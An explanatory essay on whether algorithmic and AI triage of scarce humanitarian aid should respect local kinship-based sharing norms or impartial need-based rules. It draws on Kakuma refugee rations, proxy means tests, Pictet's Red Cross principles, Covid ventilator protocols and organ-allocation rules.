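# Should AI triage of scarce aid follow local sharing norms or impartial rules?

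## Scarce aid and the software that ranks people for it

Triage is the ranking of people for help when there is too little for all. Humanitarian agencies do it with food, cash, shelter and medical care, and software now does part of the ranking. The agencies' stated principle is impartiality, which means giving help according to need alone, regardless of group or relationship, and to the most urgent cases first. Many of the communities they serve have their own sharing norms for scarce food. These norms set out who must share what with whom, often along lines of kinship and reciprocity, and social or legal pressure enforces them. In 2025, impartiality and local sharing norms conflicted in Kakuma, a refugee camp of about 300,000 people in Turkana County, Kenya.

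Until August of that year, everybody in the camp received the same amount of food aid. Then the UN's World Food Programme (WFP), short of money, sorted refugees into four categories by how vulnerable it judged them to be. Category 1, which included single mothers, new arrivals, households headed by children and people with disabilities, got 40% of a full ration, worth $8 a person each month. Category 2 got half of that. Categories 3 and 4, about a third of the camp, got nothing. This account comes from *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid*, an allAfrica article that Oxford's Refugee Studies Centre credits to Madison Bakewell, Vittorio Bruni and Olivier Sterck. Their team interviewed refugees in every category and met nobody who supported the new system. "Let everyone get the same, even if it's just a spoonful," a single mother of two told them.

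Refugees in Kakuma were already sharing food with one another. Neighbours and relatives expect a family with slightly more to help those with less, and this is often an obligation. The three researchers argue that the equal ration wasted little because nearly everyone was poor and sharing was common. The new categories made sharing harder. Households still on the list had little left to give, and giving could reveal their category. One shopkeeper, whom everyone knew and expected to help, kept helping customers who could not pay and was planning to close. Protests broke out, and police killed at least two people.

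The article bases its argument on interviews and does not measure how far sharing fell. Even an equal share of the food was inadequate. WFP reports that by the middle of 2025 the shortfall had pushed rations down to 32% of the minimum food basket, the lowest in the history of Kenya's refugee operation. WFP soon added a $4 transfer for Category 3, and the development magazine D+C later reported that Category 1 was receiving 60% of its needs, with the least vulnerable still cut off.

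### Ways of choosing who gets aid

Before August, Kakuma had a general distribution, in which everyone in a place receives aid. According to the Refugee Law Initiative's *Rethinking refugee differentiated assistance model* (2025), household size was the only fact about a family that affected its ration. Targeting, which means choosing the households or people who receive aid, then replaced the general distribution. Both approaches use an allocation rule, which determines who gets what from facts about people. The rule may be part of computer code, an agency's protocol or custom.

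Targeting can produce two kinds of error. An exclusion error leaves out someone who meets the criterion of need, and an inclusion error gives aid to someone who does not. A general distribution leads to almost no exclusion errors, at least among people the agency has registered, but many inclusion errors. A strict cut-off does the reverse. The harm from each error depends on what happens to people afterwards. In Kakuma, a wrongly included family ate slightly better or gave some food away, while a wrongly excluded one could lose all its aid.

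In community-based targeting, an aid agency lets community members or their leaders choose the recipients, on the reasoning that they know who is hungry. WFP's *Community-based Targeting Guide* traces the practice in Kenya to guidelines for the 1992 drought.

The main statistical alternative is the proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from visible facts. Building one takes a few steps. Surveyors visit a sample of households and measure in detail what each consumes, which is slow and expensive. A statistician then looks for cheap, checkable facts that go along with consumption (the roof, the livestock, the number of people) and fits a weight to each, so that

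predicted consumption = constant + (weight 1 × roof) + (weight 2 × livestock) + (weight 3 × household size) + …

After that, enumerators need to collect only the easily gathered facts from everyone else. The formula gives each household a score, and the agency sets a cutoff. Two otherwise identical households with two goats each get the same score even if only one has a generous brother, unless the formula accounts for help from relatives.

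Both methods determine who receives the aid, but recipients may then share it, and this redistribution can considerably change who eats. In Qurdubey, a displacement camp in southern Somalia, WFP listed 700 of 8,000 families to receive $55 a month. In Radio Ergo's *Little aid stretched thin among families in Qurdubey camp in Gedo*, a listed mother of seven describes giving part of her food to two neighbouring families and running short before the month ends. An unlisted man of 75 lives on flour, rice and oil from a listed family, and begs when the food runs out.

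Such gifts have more than one motive. IFPRI's *Aid dilution, graft or spreading the love* (2018), on cash transfers in Malawi, distinguishes between sharing out of social obligation, sharing because the village chief presses recipients to help other needy households, and graft, where the chief demands a cut for himself and his associates. The first two are harder to judge because they may correct what villagers see as a bad list, or they may waste the money spent on drawing it up.

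### How much is missing

Donor governments cut their aid in 2025 by more than in any earlier year on record. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts official development assistance from the main group of donor countries at $174.3 billion, down 23.1% after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates. The 2024 total was $215.1 billion, according to an OECD press release (2026). Humanitarian aid, the part that pays for emergency food and shelter, fell faster, by 35.8% to $15.5 billion. The United States accounted for three quarters of the overall decline. These figures are preliminary, and final ones are due in December 2026. In June, the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecast that net aid would fall another 6.9% in 2026, which would leave humanitarian aid 40.3% and food aid 44.5% below their 2024 levels.

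OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, counted 239 million people in need in its annual appeal, *The 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview*. It proposed to help 135 million of them for $33 billion, and within that plan it gave priority to 87 million people, at a cost of $23 billion. According to UN Geneva's *Press conference Tom Fletcher* (2026), Fletcher, who heads OCHA, described the 87 million in this "hyper-prioritized plan" as those "in greatest need". They make up a little over a third of the people OCHA counted as in need. The smaller plan costs more per person, about $264 against $244 for the wider one, so it saves money only by helping fewer people.

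OCHA had first cut an appeal down in this way in June 2025. Its planners started with areas at level 4 or 5 (extreme or catastrophic) on a scale that ranks the severity of need. They then prioritized life-saving support among the activities already in the country plans, according to OCHA (2025). This is very large-scale triage by an impartial rule, and OCHA says it is based on impartiality. But the severity scale ranks only areas. A district at level 5 still contains families with some grain left and families with none, and kinship and custom come in when somebody has to choose between them.

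In its latest appeal, launched on 7 December 2026, the UN asks for $37 billion to help 148 million people in 41 countries in 2027, according to Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026). Aid reached 95 million people in 2026, but 31 million with severe needs received none. By the time of the launch, donors had funded 45% of the 2026 appeal, and OCHA estimated that 234 million people were in need, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026).

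### What the software does

People in the aid sector use "AI" loosely. Giulio Coppi of the digital-rights group Access Now prefers "algorithmic tools", meaning software that uses data analysis, statistics or self-learning logic to predict, decide or advise. That definition includes a proxy means test run on a computer, which belongs in this discussion because such scoring already helps decide who gets aid.

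In Lebanon, WFP has applied what it calls econometric scores to Syrian refugee households, together with rules about where families live and what protection risks they face. For the cycle from November 2025 to April 2026, new survey data indicated that 838,000 refugees were eligible, but WFP and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, had money for only 422,000. Even an error-free formula would have left out 416,000 eligible people. Dunsch's *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis* describes a large WFP evaluation in Lebanon that compared three methods built on proxy means tests with one that selects households by fixed categories. Scores can also draw on data collected without enumerators, as in Togo, where the Novissi programme ranked households by their mobile-phone records.

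WFP's *2026 Targeting Cycle*, a notice to refugees, shows most plainly what a score means for the person scored. Families who were not selected cannot appeal this time, although they could in earlier years, because WFP and UNHCR have already used the available budget to include as many families as possible. The budget limit explains why no more families can be added, but not why a family can't appeal a wrong score, because correcting the score would change who is on the list without making it longer.

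A planner goes a step further than a score and works out how to divide a fixed stock or budget. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes one at the trial stage. A small model converts the data agencies collect at registration into values on seven ethical criteria, weighs them, predicts outcomes for each household and then fills a queue up to the limit of the budget. A person reviews the queue, and the software may not reject anyone by itself. Nowak wants the weights to come eventually from people around the world working through allocation dilemmas in six languages. So far they come from 5.6 million simulated sessions, with preferences that Nowak fixed in advance to see whether the model could recover them. It did, and the planner came within one per cent of the best achievable plan. No one has yet tested whether real people hold such preferences or whether the resulting plans would help anyone.

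AllotNet also faces a central conflict over kinship. Nowak names favouritism towards one's own group and cold cost-effectiveness as the two dangers in allocating aid. He also wants a rule in code to "carry the judgement of many cultures". If a culture judges that relatives come first, the rule cannot both carry that judgement and avoid favouritism. Nowak is withholding the names of the seven criteria until August 2030 to avoid influencing participants, so outsiders cannot yet check whether family ties are among them.

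Language models, AI systems trained on text, are the most flexible of these tools and the least settled in aid work. Someone can give one a set of case notes and ask who should come first, without a formula or agreed criteria. Drawing on 70 interviews and a document review, Coppi (2026) suggests in *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI* that the sector favours narrow, single-task systems. Some agencies have tested more general applications in closed environments but do not fully trust them. Formal adoption is slow, but staff are experimenting on their own, and updates to software that agencies already own add AI functions unannounced. Ranking recipients by language model is therefore best treated as a trial-stage use, although a caseworker can start doing it with a chatbot without any procurement decision.

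### Ten households

A small invented case shows what each rule does. Ten households of equal size each need 60 units of food to survive. Some belong to a lineage, a group of relatives who trace their descent from a common ancestor. Six are in lineage A and two are in lineage B. The other two, D1 and D2, are displaced families with no kin in the area. An agency arrives with 150 units of aid.

| Household | Kin group | Units held | Compared with the 60 needed |
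|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Lineage A | 10 | 50 short |
| A2 to A6 | Lineage A | 80 each | 20 spare each |
| B1 | Lineage B | 10 | 50 short |
| B2 | Lineage B | 70 | 10 spare |
| D1 | None | 10 | 50 short |
| D2 | None | 10 | 50 short |

Together, the households hold 510 units of food and need 600, so without aid even perfect sharing would not feed everyone. With the aid they have 660, enough for all ten if those with a surplus share with those that are short.

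Suppose the agency follows a kin-blind rule, one that considers only what each household holds. It finds four equally destitute households: A1, B1, D1 and D2. Bringing all four up to 60 would take 200 units, and the agency has 150. Splitting the aid evenly would give each 37.5 units and leave all four at 47.5, below what they need to survive. Because all four are equally needy, the agency draws lots to choose three households, gives each of them 50 units, and gives the fourth nothing.

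Each of them has a three in four chance of being helped. The one that loses the draw stays at 10 units if nobody shares. The agency has measured everything correctly and made no inclusion error. The single exclusion error comes entirely from the shortage, so better data would not remove it. Half the time, the household left out will be one of the two displaced families, who have no relatives nearby to ask for a share.

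## Impartiality in humanitarian ethics and law

The agency that drew lots among four equally hungry households acted impartially, as humanitarian agencies use the word. Another agency could have chosen its three households by a finer measure of need and also called its choice impartial. "Need alone" doesn't specify how finely to measure need or how to break ties, so anyone who writes it into software has to decide both.

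The usual wording of the impartiality principle comes from the seven Fundamental Principles that the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement proclaimed in Vienna in 1965. Under it, the Movement "makes no discrimination as to nationality, race, religious beliefs, class or political opinions", tries only to relieve suffering, and gives priority to the most urgent cases. A later version adds that people's needs alone should guide the work, and *Imperfect relief* (DuBois and Healy, 2024) reports that much of the aid sector has adopted that version. The principles remain official doctrine. In *Sixty years on*, Krähenbühl (2025) argued as head of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that the Movement must live by them and not just remember them.

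### Three demands under one name

The standard reading comes from Jean Pictet's 1979 commentary, *The Fundamental Principles of the Red Cross*. Pictet, the ICRC lawyer whose earlier study was the source of the 1965 text, thought the official wording conflated separate ideas. According to an ICRC library guide, he had listed them in 1955 as equality, due proportion and impartiality.

Non-discrimination means that nobody is denied help because of the group they belong to. Pictet describes a small-town hospital at the end of the Second World War, where an officer arrived with wounded men and told the woman in charge to put out the enemy wounded who filled her beds. She answered, "Over my dead body," and he moved on. Kinship is not on the 1965 list of forbidden grounds, but Pictet reads the list as flagrant examples rather than a complete set. An agency that fed one lineage before another because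 of descent would break the rule.

Proportionality is the principle that an agency should give more aid, or give it sooner, to people in worse distress, so it involves treating people unequally.

Pictet used "impartiality" only for a quality of the individual aid worker, who must apply the rules without favouring friends or being prejudiced against people he dislikes. A worker who moves his cousin up the list is partial, even if his agency's protocol does not discriminate between lineages.

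Later codes keep these ideas but weight them differently. The 1994 Code of Conduct for the Movement and NGOs forbids adverse distinction "of any kind" and has agencies calculate priorities "on the basis of need alone". OCHA puts need first, which Glasman, in *The invention of impartiality*, says makes non-discrimination a mere consequence of measuring need. The Sphere Handbook, the sector's main manual of minimum standards, calls for aid according to need and in proportion to it. The Core Humanitarian Standard is vaguer. DuBois and Healy object that it called for impartial assistance based on needs without directing agencies to prioritize those most in need. Its 2024 revision promises people support in line with their specific needs and priorities, but it doesn't specify who should come first either.

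### Neutrality, equal shares and lives saved

A neutral organisation refuses to judge between the parties to a conflict, whereas an impartial one constantly makes judgements, using rules it fixed in advance. A rebel medic who treats the worst wounded first, whatever their uniform, is impartial but not neutral. In the *Interview with Nils Melzer*, the ICRC's director of law and policy calls neutrality an indispensable professional stance for an intermediary and says it does not express moral indifference. Devidal (2024) notes in *Lost in digital translation?* that not every humanitarian organisation has to adopt neutrality.

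Impartiality also requires unequal shares when needs are unequal. Pictet imagines a picnicker with two pieces of bread left who meets two travellers. One has just eaten and the other has had nothing all day, so the hungry one should get both pieces. By this standard, the single mother in Kakuma who wanted an equal spoonful for everyone was not asking for impartiality. Pictet's commentary gives her some support, though, because he grants that comparing people's troubles takes time and that a large institution cannot go into every case. Where nearly everyone is about equally poor, an equal ration may match need better than a bad ranking.

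Saving the most lives is yet another aim. Suppose one surgeon has two wounded patients. Without an operation, P will die within the hour and Q will die by tomorrow, though Q can safely wait a few hours. An operation gives P a 20% chance of surviving and Q a 90% chance. The table gives the average number of lives saved with supplies for two operations and with supplies for only one.

| Rule | Supplies for two operations | Supplies for one |
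|---|---|---|
| Most urgent first | P, then Q: 1.1 | P: 0.2 |
| Most lives saved | P, then Q: 1.1 | Q: 0.9 |
| Lottery | Random order: 1.0 | Random choice: 0.55 |

With supplies for two, treating P first does Q no harm, and the urgency rule saves the most lives. With supplies for one, treating P instead of Q saves 0.7 fewer lives on average. None of these rules considers who P and Q are or whom they are related to, so each has a claim to be impartial. "Most urgent first" works well when everyone in the queue will eventually be treated, but it is much harder to defend when some never will be.

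Pictet writes that anyone with a single dose of serum for two sick people has to choose between them, because half a dose cures neither. He knew of doctors who had treated only patients with some chance of survival, and he left that decision to their consciences. In such extreme cases, he says, the worker must choose by the "social and human attitudes prevailing in the community to which he belongs". The worker might prefer people with family responsibilities, the young or women, or might leave the choice to chance.

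Pictet's commentary, the leading one on impartiality, lets a community's norms settle some cases that cannot be decided by need. But Pictet means the worker's own community, which for a foreign doctor is not the patients'. He also writes later that legitimate distinctions rest on suffering, needs and natural weaknesses "and on these alone", which is hard to reconcile with a preference for parents.

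### The medical rule in the law of war

The law allows less latitude. The First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick soldiers, permits priority in treatment only for urgent medical reasons. Article 10 of the *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, which states adopted in 1977, allows no distinction among the wounded and sick "founded on any grounds other than medical ones". Article 9 also rules out adverse distinction by "birth or other status". Under these treaties, a military surgeon needs a medical reason to treat a cousin before a stranger, or a father of five before a bachelor. The treaties are less decisive between P and Q. The Protocol seems to permit either choice, because urgency and prognosis are both medical grounds, but the Convention's word "urgent" favours P.

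The duty to care for the wounded falls on the party that has them in its power, according to the ICRC's online casebook. In practice, that means states and their armed forces, including military medical services. Additional Protocol I covers international conflicts and binds the states that have joined it, which do not include the United States. In civil wars, Article 3 common to all four Geneva Conventions requires "each Party to the conflict", including rebel groups, to care for the wounded and sick. The ICRC's *Commentary of 2016, Article 3* (2016) discusses that phrase. Additional Protocol II adds the medical-grounds rule for the civil wars it covers.

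None of this decides who gets maize in Kakuma or a ventilator in a peacetime hospital, which has its own protocols. For aid agencies, impartiality is more a condition of access. Common Article 3 lets an "impartial humanitarian body" offer its services to the warring parties, and lawyers widely take it to mean that a government needs good cause to refuse. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that US aid to the Nicaraguan opposition was not humanitarian because it went to only one side. DuBois and Healy, who recount the case, add that key donors require grant recipients to commit to the humanitarian principles. An agency that chose recipients by kinship could therefore lose funding and access even if it broke no treaty.

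### Why agencies hold to it

The moral reason for impartiality is that people count equally. Pictet, however, calls equality of rights a postulate that society adopted largely for practical reasons, since nobody could fit treatment to each person's nature without error and favouritism.

Pictet has a stronger argument about people whom nobody helps. Families look after their dependants and believers help fellow believers, which he calls "only human". When a dam collapsed at Fréjus in southern France, donors gave millions of francs for two or three thousand victims. A simultaneous appeal for hundreds of thousands of displaced people in the Far East raised a "ridiculously small amount". Some people have no true neighbours, he writes, and the Red Cross exists partly for them. D1 and D2, the displaced households with no kin in the area, are such people. On this view, impartial aid fills the gaps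 that partial help leaves, and relatives may go on favouring one another.

Impartiality can also help agencies gain access, because an agency that visibly helps by need can ask both sides of a conflict to let it through. DuBois and Healy cite research by Haver and Carter in Afghanistan, Somalia, South Sudan and Syria, which found that agencies got better access when they set out to reach those most in need instead of working wherever it was easy. The finding fits the theory, but it may partly reflect skill, since agencies that negotiate well are better able to aim for harder places.

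A fixed rule also protects the workers who apply it. If they may consider only need, they can cite the rule when an officer, a chief or a cousin asks for special treatment. The rule protects them less against pressure from donors. During the Second World War, the ICRC carried huge numbers of parcels to prisoners whose home countries could supply them, while other prisoners got nothing. It asked donors to let it redirect some parcels to the neediest, but according to Pictet they rarely agreed.

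### When need outruns means

Joël Glasman, a historian at the University of Bayreuth, doubts that "need alone" is as timeless a principle as aid agencies suggest. The 1864 Geneva Convention required only that armies care for the wounded of any nation. Pictet added proportionality in 1955, when the ICRC was facing criticism for its wartime record and the national Red Cross societies were challenging its authority. The idea suited the ICRC, which had no population of its own to favour. Pictet borrowed it from military triage, which served partly to preserve an army's fighting force.

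An institution's self-interest doesn't make its principle wrong. Glasman also calls the two clauses contradictory because one forbids distinctions and the other requires them, but those distinctions are on different grounds. He argues more persuasively that once agencies have to calculate need, authority shifts from people who simply know the family to whoever does the calculating. The proxy means test puts that shift into practice.

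Hugo Slim, a scholar of humanitarian ethics, thinks that impartiality gives too little guidance once urgent cases overwhelm the aid available. He made the case in GPPi's *Painful Choices* (2024), an essay about aid in the climate emergency. If helping a desperate person costs more in place X than in place Y, agencies could help more people by choosing Y, and "most urgent first" does not tell them whether to do so. Slim proposes seven criteria:

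- urgency
- how badly people suffer, given their capacity to cope
- future as well as present needs
- proximity and social bonds
- feasibility
- whether someone else has the capacity to help
- the balance between public help and what people can do for themselves

Slim departs furthest from Pictet on social bonds. He holds that attachments to "kin of some kind" create genuine moral claims. He calls favouring such people "reasonable discrimination" and wants the principle of impartiality revised to allow for it.

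A defender of the older principle can accept much of this without revising the principle. A person whom others will feed needs less from the agency, so a good measure of need already includes other people's capacity to help. Social bonds are harder to fit into a measure of need. But Slim applies them mainly to governments and citizens, and he thinks they count for more when others are well placed to care for the people left out. Nobody is well placed to care for D1 and D2. An official handing out pooled food is also not in a brother's position, whatever brothers owe each other. Slim assigns no weights to his seven criteria, so two planners could apply them all honestly and produce different lists.

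Slim was writing about future climate disasters, but the aid cuts of 2025 and 2026 caused the problem sooner. Agencies still ranked people by need but could help only as many as their budgets allowed, as happened in Lebanon. A ranking meant to set the order in which people received aid now also determined who received none.

Starting from the worst-hit areas, as OCHA did, could also place a starving family in a less affected district below a family that was coping in a worse-hit one. Pictet wanted the principle to refer to the suffering of individuals, and a ranking of districts can't show how much each person is suffering.

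### Agencies that fall short of their own principle

DuBois and Healy attribute much of the trouble to how agencies practise impartiality. Marc DuBois is a consultant, and the late Sean Healy led reflection and analysis at Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). They draw on documents, 27 interviews and long experience of MSF. This is good evidence that a problem exists, but weaker evidence of how common it is.

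DuBois and Healy argue that agencies have shifted from helping those most in need to helping people in need, which is easier. For example, a team sets up in the town with the airstrip, as the government and the colonial authorities did before it, and indigenous communities far from the road go without. Agencies can also use fixed lists of "vulnerable groups" instead of finding out who is worst off. Kakuma's Category 1, which includes single mothers and child-headed households, carries this risk because a destitute married couple might fit none of its groups. In a 2022 report they cite, only 36% of the aid recipients surveyed thought that aid went to the people who needed it most.

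Studies in Afghanistan, Nigeria and the Philippines have found that aid to selected individuals can weaken solidarity and stir up grievances. DuBois and Healy suggest that when a community decides to share aid in its own way, an agency could treat the decision as fulfilling impartiality, understood in communal terms, rather than as a regrettable compromise. They concede that agencies may be right to fear bias, corruption and the exclusion of vulnerable people, but argue that people have the right, within some bounds, "to get things wrong in their own house".

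Calling a community's decision impartial because the community made it makes the word too broad. A village that leaves out displaced strangers would then have treated them impartially, and the principle would no longer protect them. The strangers would also suffer for a mistake that others made. "Deference" would be a clearer term for the arrangement, meaning that an agency lets a community's norm determine, or help determine, an allocation it could have made by another rule. Agencies could then defend deference on its merits.

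Agencies can fairly defend imperfect compliance. Pictet himself treated the principles as ideals to work towards, and DuBois and Healy agree that nobody should spend an exorbitant share of the budget on ten people in a very remote place. But they ask agencies to discuss such compromises openly and answer for them. Several of their interviewees said that field staff discuss compromises only in private because they fear headquarters or donors.

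### When an opaque system makes the choice

A programmer can't leave hard cases to the doctor's conscience, the way Pictet could. Humanitarians value the looseness of their principles because it lets them adapt, but a planner that divides a fixed stock needs an exact instruction for P and Q. Whoever writes that instruction chooses one impartial rule over another, possibly without noticing.

Software can remove the personal favouritism of the people who allocate aid. But it can still discriminate if the facts it relies on suit one group's way of life better than another's, and it will repeat the error across a whole country. Devidal, a policy adviser at the ICRC, is especially concerned about proportionality. He argues that an agency must be able to explain why it met some needs and not others in order to demonstrate impartiality. It can't do so if a company keeps the software's workings secret,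 or if even the engineers can't trace how the inputs produced a ranking. Errors in measuring need can then spread unnoticed.

He also worries about people who leave few digital traces. By the estimate he uses, 2.7 billion people, about a third of the world, had no internet connection, and they were concentrated in the regions where many aid operations take place. A system that learns from digital records may miss some of the neediest people. Changing the formula's weights won't correct that exclusion error, because these people are not in the data.

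One reply is that a committee or a tired caseworker can't always say why one family came first either. Some writers on medical AI add that proven accuracy matters more than an explanation. That defence depends on somebody checking the results. A hospital can find out whether its patients recovered, but an aid agency would have to follow the households it turned away to see whether they went hungry.

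Much of the software now in use is simple enough to explain. An agency could print the weights of a proxy means test on a single page. Language models are harder to explain because a model can generate a fluent reason for any ranking, but that reason may not match how it produced the ranking. A caseworker who passes the reason on to a family may be misinforming them about why they were refused.

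## Which personal ties triage rules exclude and admit

Armies and hospitals had triage rules long before triage software existed, and their protocols are precedents for deciding which facts about a person should count. Medical triage protocols almost always exclude family, friendship and group membership, while some rules for allocating organs and subsidized housing explicitly consider them.

Dominique Larrey, Napoleon's surgeon, wrote in memoirs published between 1812 and 1817 that it was necessary to begin with the most dangerously injured, "without regard to rank or distinction" (quoted in *Historical developments in casualty evacuation and triage*). In an army, rank was probably the most likely reason for treating a man sooner. The laws of war later excluded much more by allowing priority only on medical grounds. According to the National Museum of Civil War Medicine's *The Development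 of Triage*, Larrey's order differed from what people later called triage. He began with those who would die soonest, whereas many later systems also consider whom treatment can save.

Rescuers use an even simpler method to sort people after a train crash or a bombing. In START, developed in California in the 1980s, the rescuer tells everyone who can walk to move aside and gives them green tags. The rescuer then checks each remaining person's breathing, circulation and ability to follow a simple command. People who don't breathe even after the rescuer opens their airway get a black tag. Anyone else who fails a check gets a red tag and is treated first, and the rest get yellow. This takes about a minute per person, so nobody has time to ask who is related to whom. A hospital with 90 minutes and full records could ask, so its protocol has to exclude family ties deliberately.

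### From a survival score to a place in the queue

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many American hospitals prepared for a shortage of ventilators by adopting points systems. One influential model came from the University of Pittsburgh. Its first version, White's *Model hospital policy for allocation of ventilators* (2020), aimed mainly to maximize survival. NCHA's *North Carolina Protocol for Allocating Scarce Inpatient Critical Care Resources* (2020) adapted it within weeks. The university's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) made fair access a second goal.

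The 2021 policy gives higher priority to patients with lower scores. A patient gets one to four points for the risk of dying in hospital, depending on which quarter of the risk scale they fall in, and four more if doctors expect them to die within a year even if they recover from the acute illness. The triage team subtracts one point if the patient is a frontline essential worker and another if they live in a highly disadvantaged neighbourhood. Hospitals can use the raw scores or group them by colour: red for 1 to 3, orange for 4 and 5, and yellow for 6 to 8.

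| Patient | Risk of dying in hospital | Death expected within a year | Deductions | Score and group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J, 35, accountant | 30% (2 points) | No | None | 2, red |
| K, 50, accountant | 80% (4 points) | No | None | 4, orange |
| L, 62, bus driver in a very poor area | 80% (4 points) | No | 2 | 2, red |
| M, 50, accountant | 30% (2 points) | Yes (4 points) | None | 6, yellow |

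J and L have tied scores. When tied patients differ significantly in age, the younger one gets priority, so J goes first. If J and L were of similar age, the team would choose at random. At least twice a day, hospital leaders and triage officers decide how far down the priority order they can provide ventilators.

If L had the best survival odds, the sum would be −1, although the policy's stated range is 1 to 8. A triage officer would immediately see that −1 means top priority, but a programmer would have to write a rule for it.

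Many protocols estimated patients' chances of survival with SOFA, a score that grades organ failure. The Pittsburgh policy favours another score, LAPS2, citing evidence that SOFA predicted Covid deaths poorly and was miscalibrated in ways that would unfairly disadvantage Black patients.

The Pittsburgh triage policy gives patients no priority for kinship or for having children to support. It also excludes perceived social worth, insurance and immigration status. It considers an address only as a sign of disadvantage, so living near the hospital does not help. Relatives are to be informed and may appeal. An appeal against a first decision can succeed only if the team got the score or the tiebreaker wrong, but WFP and UNHCR offered unselected families in Lebanon even less.

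### The doctor's own patient

The tie between doctor and patient is the one these protocols exclude most carefully. At Pittsburgh, an experienced critical care or emergency physician serves as triage officer and applies the rules with a small team; the treating doctor does not decide. The policy's reasons are to maintain objectivity, avoid conflicts of commitment and spare clinicians moral distress. A doctor is supposed to advocate for their own patient, and can't do that properly while also judging whether another patient has a better claim. SCHA's *Allocation of Scarce Resources During Public Health Emergency*, from South Carolina's hospital association, excludes triage team members from decisions about their own patients.

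When someone other than the treating clinician makes the triage decision, that person knows less about the patient. The Pittsburgh policy partly makes up for this by having the triage team consult the treating clinicians when it reassesses people already on ventilators. Community-based targeting instead lets people who know the households choose which ones receive aid, and many of those people will be related to some of the households.

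### Eight principles and a warning from Seattle

The Pittsburgh point system combines several moral principles. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, compared eight such principles. They reject a principle as "flawed" if it counts something irrelevant. They call a principle "insufficient" if it leaves out something relevant, but it can still be part of a larger system.

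| Principle | Verdict | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Include | Hard to corrupt, but blind to all differences |
| First come, first served | Exclude | Favours the wealthy, powerful and well connected |
| Sickest first | Exclude | Ignores how much treatment will help, and those who fall ill later |
| Youngest first | Include | Helps people who have had the least life |
| Most lives saved | Include | Benefits the greatest number |
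| Most life-years saved | Include | More years are better, though their distribution matters |
| Instrumental value | Include in some public health emergencies | Saves people who will help others |
| Reciprocity | Include only for irreplaceable people who have suffered serious losses | Rewards sacrifice, but may need intrusive inquiries |

Persad and colleagues' objection to "sickest first" also counts against the humanitarian rule of most urgent first. They argue that "sickest first" suits only temporary shortages, as the case of P and Q suggested, and that in a permanent shortage, how sick someone happens to be today is morally arbitrary. The objection applies imperfectly to food, which, unlike a donor heart, can be divided among several people.

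Their own proposal, the "complete lives system", gives the best chances to people between about 15 and 40. They reply to the charge of ageism that everyone who is 65 was once 25. That reply answers old people's complaint better than it answers the complaint of small children, who have lived the least but still rank below adolescents. The proposal justifies this ranking by the education and care that adolescents have already received.

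Persad and colleagues discuss personal ties in their account of Seattle, where committees in the 1960s chose patients for scarce dialysis machines. The committees considered dependants and social worth as well as prognosis, and the policy favoured parents and churchgoers. A critic wrote at the time that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure", referring to the unmarried writer who lived alone in the woods. Persad and colleagues call it inappropriate to have favoured carers of dependants, though Pictet had allowed a similar preference in extreme cases. They also warn against writing a society's mainstream values into allocation. The preference for parents had some basis, since children lose something when a parent dies, but committees that scored family life were soon scoring respectability too.

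In March 2020, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, turned these ideas into six recommendations:

- maximize benefits
- give priority to health workers
- use random selection between patients with similar prognoses, rather than first come, first served
- adapt the priorities to the treatment and the evidence
- recognize people who take part in research
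- apply the same principles to patients with and without Covid-19

Their objection to queues is partly about place, since in an emergency a queue unfairly benefits people who live near a hospital.

Health workers get priority because of what they do for others. Emanuel and colleagues write that these workers are not "somehow more worthy", and warn against stretching the exception to cover the rich, the famous or the politically powerful. They acknowledge that a nurse who needs a ventilator may not get back to work in time to help anyone, but add that priority recognizes the risk she took and may discourage absenteeism.

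Pittsburgh bases the deduction on the debt owed for that risk, so it extends the deduction to grocery clerks and farm workers. Most of them would not qualify under the 2009 test, which reserves reciprocity for irreplaceable people.

### Organs for relatives, registrants and neighbours

Living donors may give a kidney to a brother, a spouse or a friend without a committee asking whether a stranger needs it more. The recipient benefits, and others on the waiting list benefit a little, because the queue is one person shorter and the kidney would otherwise have stayed in the donor. Patients with no willing relative still have to wait. Regulators almost everywhere accept that a person's kidney is theirs to give, provided nobody sells it or coerces the donor.

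Donors have less say over who receives their organs after they die. In 1998 a hospital in Sheffield, England, accepted a dead man's organs on his family's condition that they go to a white patient, and a government inquiry condemned the condition. Ten years later, British officials refused to let a dead woman's kidney go to her mother, who was waiting for one, and gave the daughter's organs to strangers. British guidance issued in 2010 lets officials consider a request that an organ go to a close relative or friend, as long as nobody else needs it urgently. American rules let a donor's family name an individual recipient but not a group.

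Israel admits family ties in a different way, through its rules for organ transplants. A 2008 law, which the country began applying to waiting lists in 2012, gives extra priority to people who signed a donor card at least three years earlier. People whose parent, child, sibling or spouse has signed one get a smaller increase. The largest increase goes to people whose close relative donated organs after death and to some living donors. The most urgent heart, lung and liver patients still come first.

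Lawmakers accepted two justifications for the priority rule, that it was fair to people willing to donate and that it might increase the supply of organs. Consent to donation among families who were asked rose from under half to around 55%. But a publicity campaign ran at the same time, so the increase can't all be attributed to the rule.

The Israeli rule disadvantages people who won't sign a donor card, including many ultra-Orthodox Jews who do not accept brain death as death, and people with few close relatives who could sign. Signers could also make donation conditional on a clergyman's approval, so some gained priority with little chance of ever donating. Persad and colleagues think past organ donors deserve reciprocity because they made a serious sacrifice. Signing a card is not a serious sacrifice, and having a sister who signed one is even less of one. The family part of the rule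 therefore has to be justified by its ability to increase the supply of organs.

For decades, the United States offered most organs from dead donors first to patients listed in the local donation area, even when a sicker patient was waiting just across the boundary. Under federal regulations from 2000, allocation was not supposed to depend on where a patient lived or registered, except where other requirements such as avoiding waste made it necessary, but the old areas stayed in use. Persad and colleagues complained in 2009 that well-off patients put themselves on several lists, so a rule that seemed to favour local people partly rewarded those who could afford to travel.

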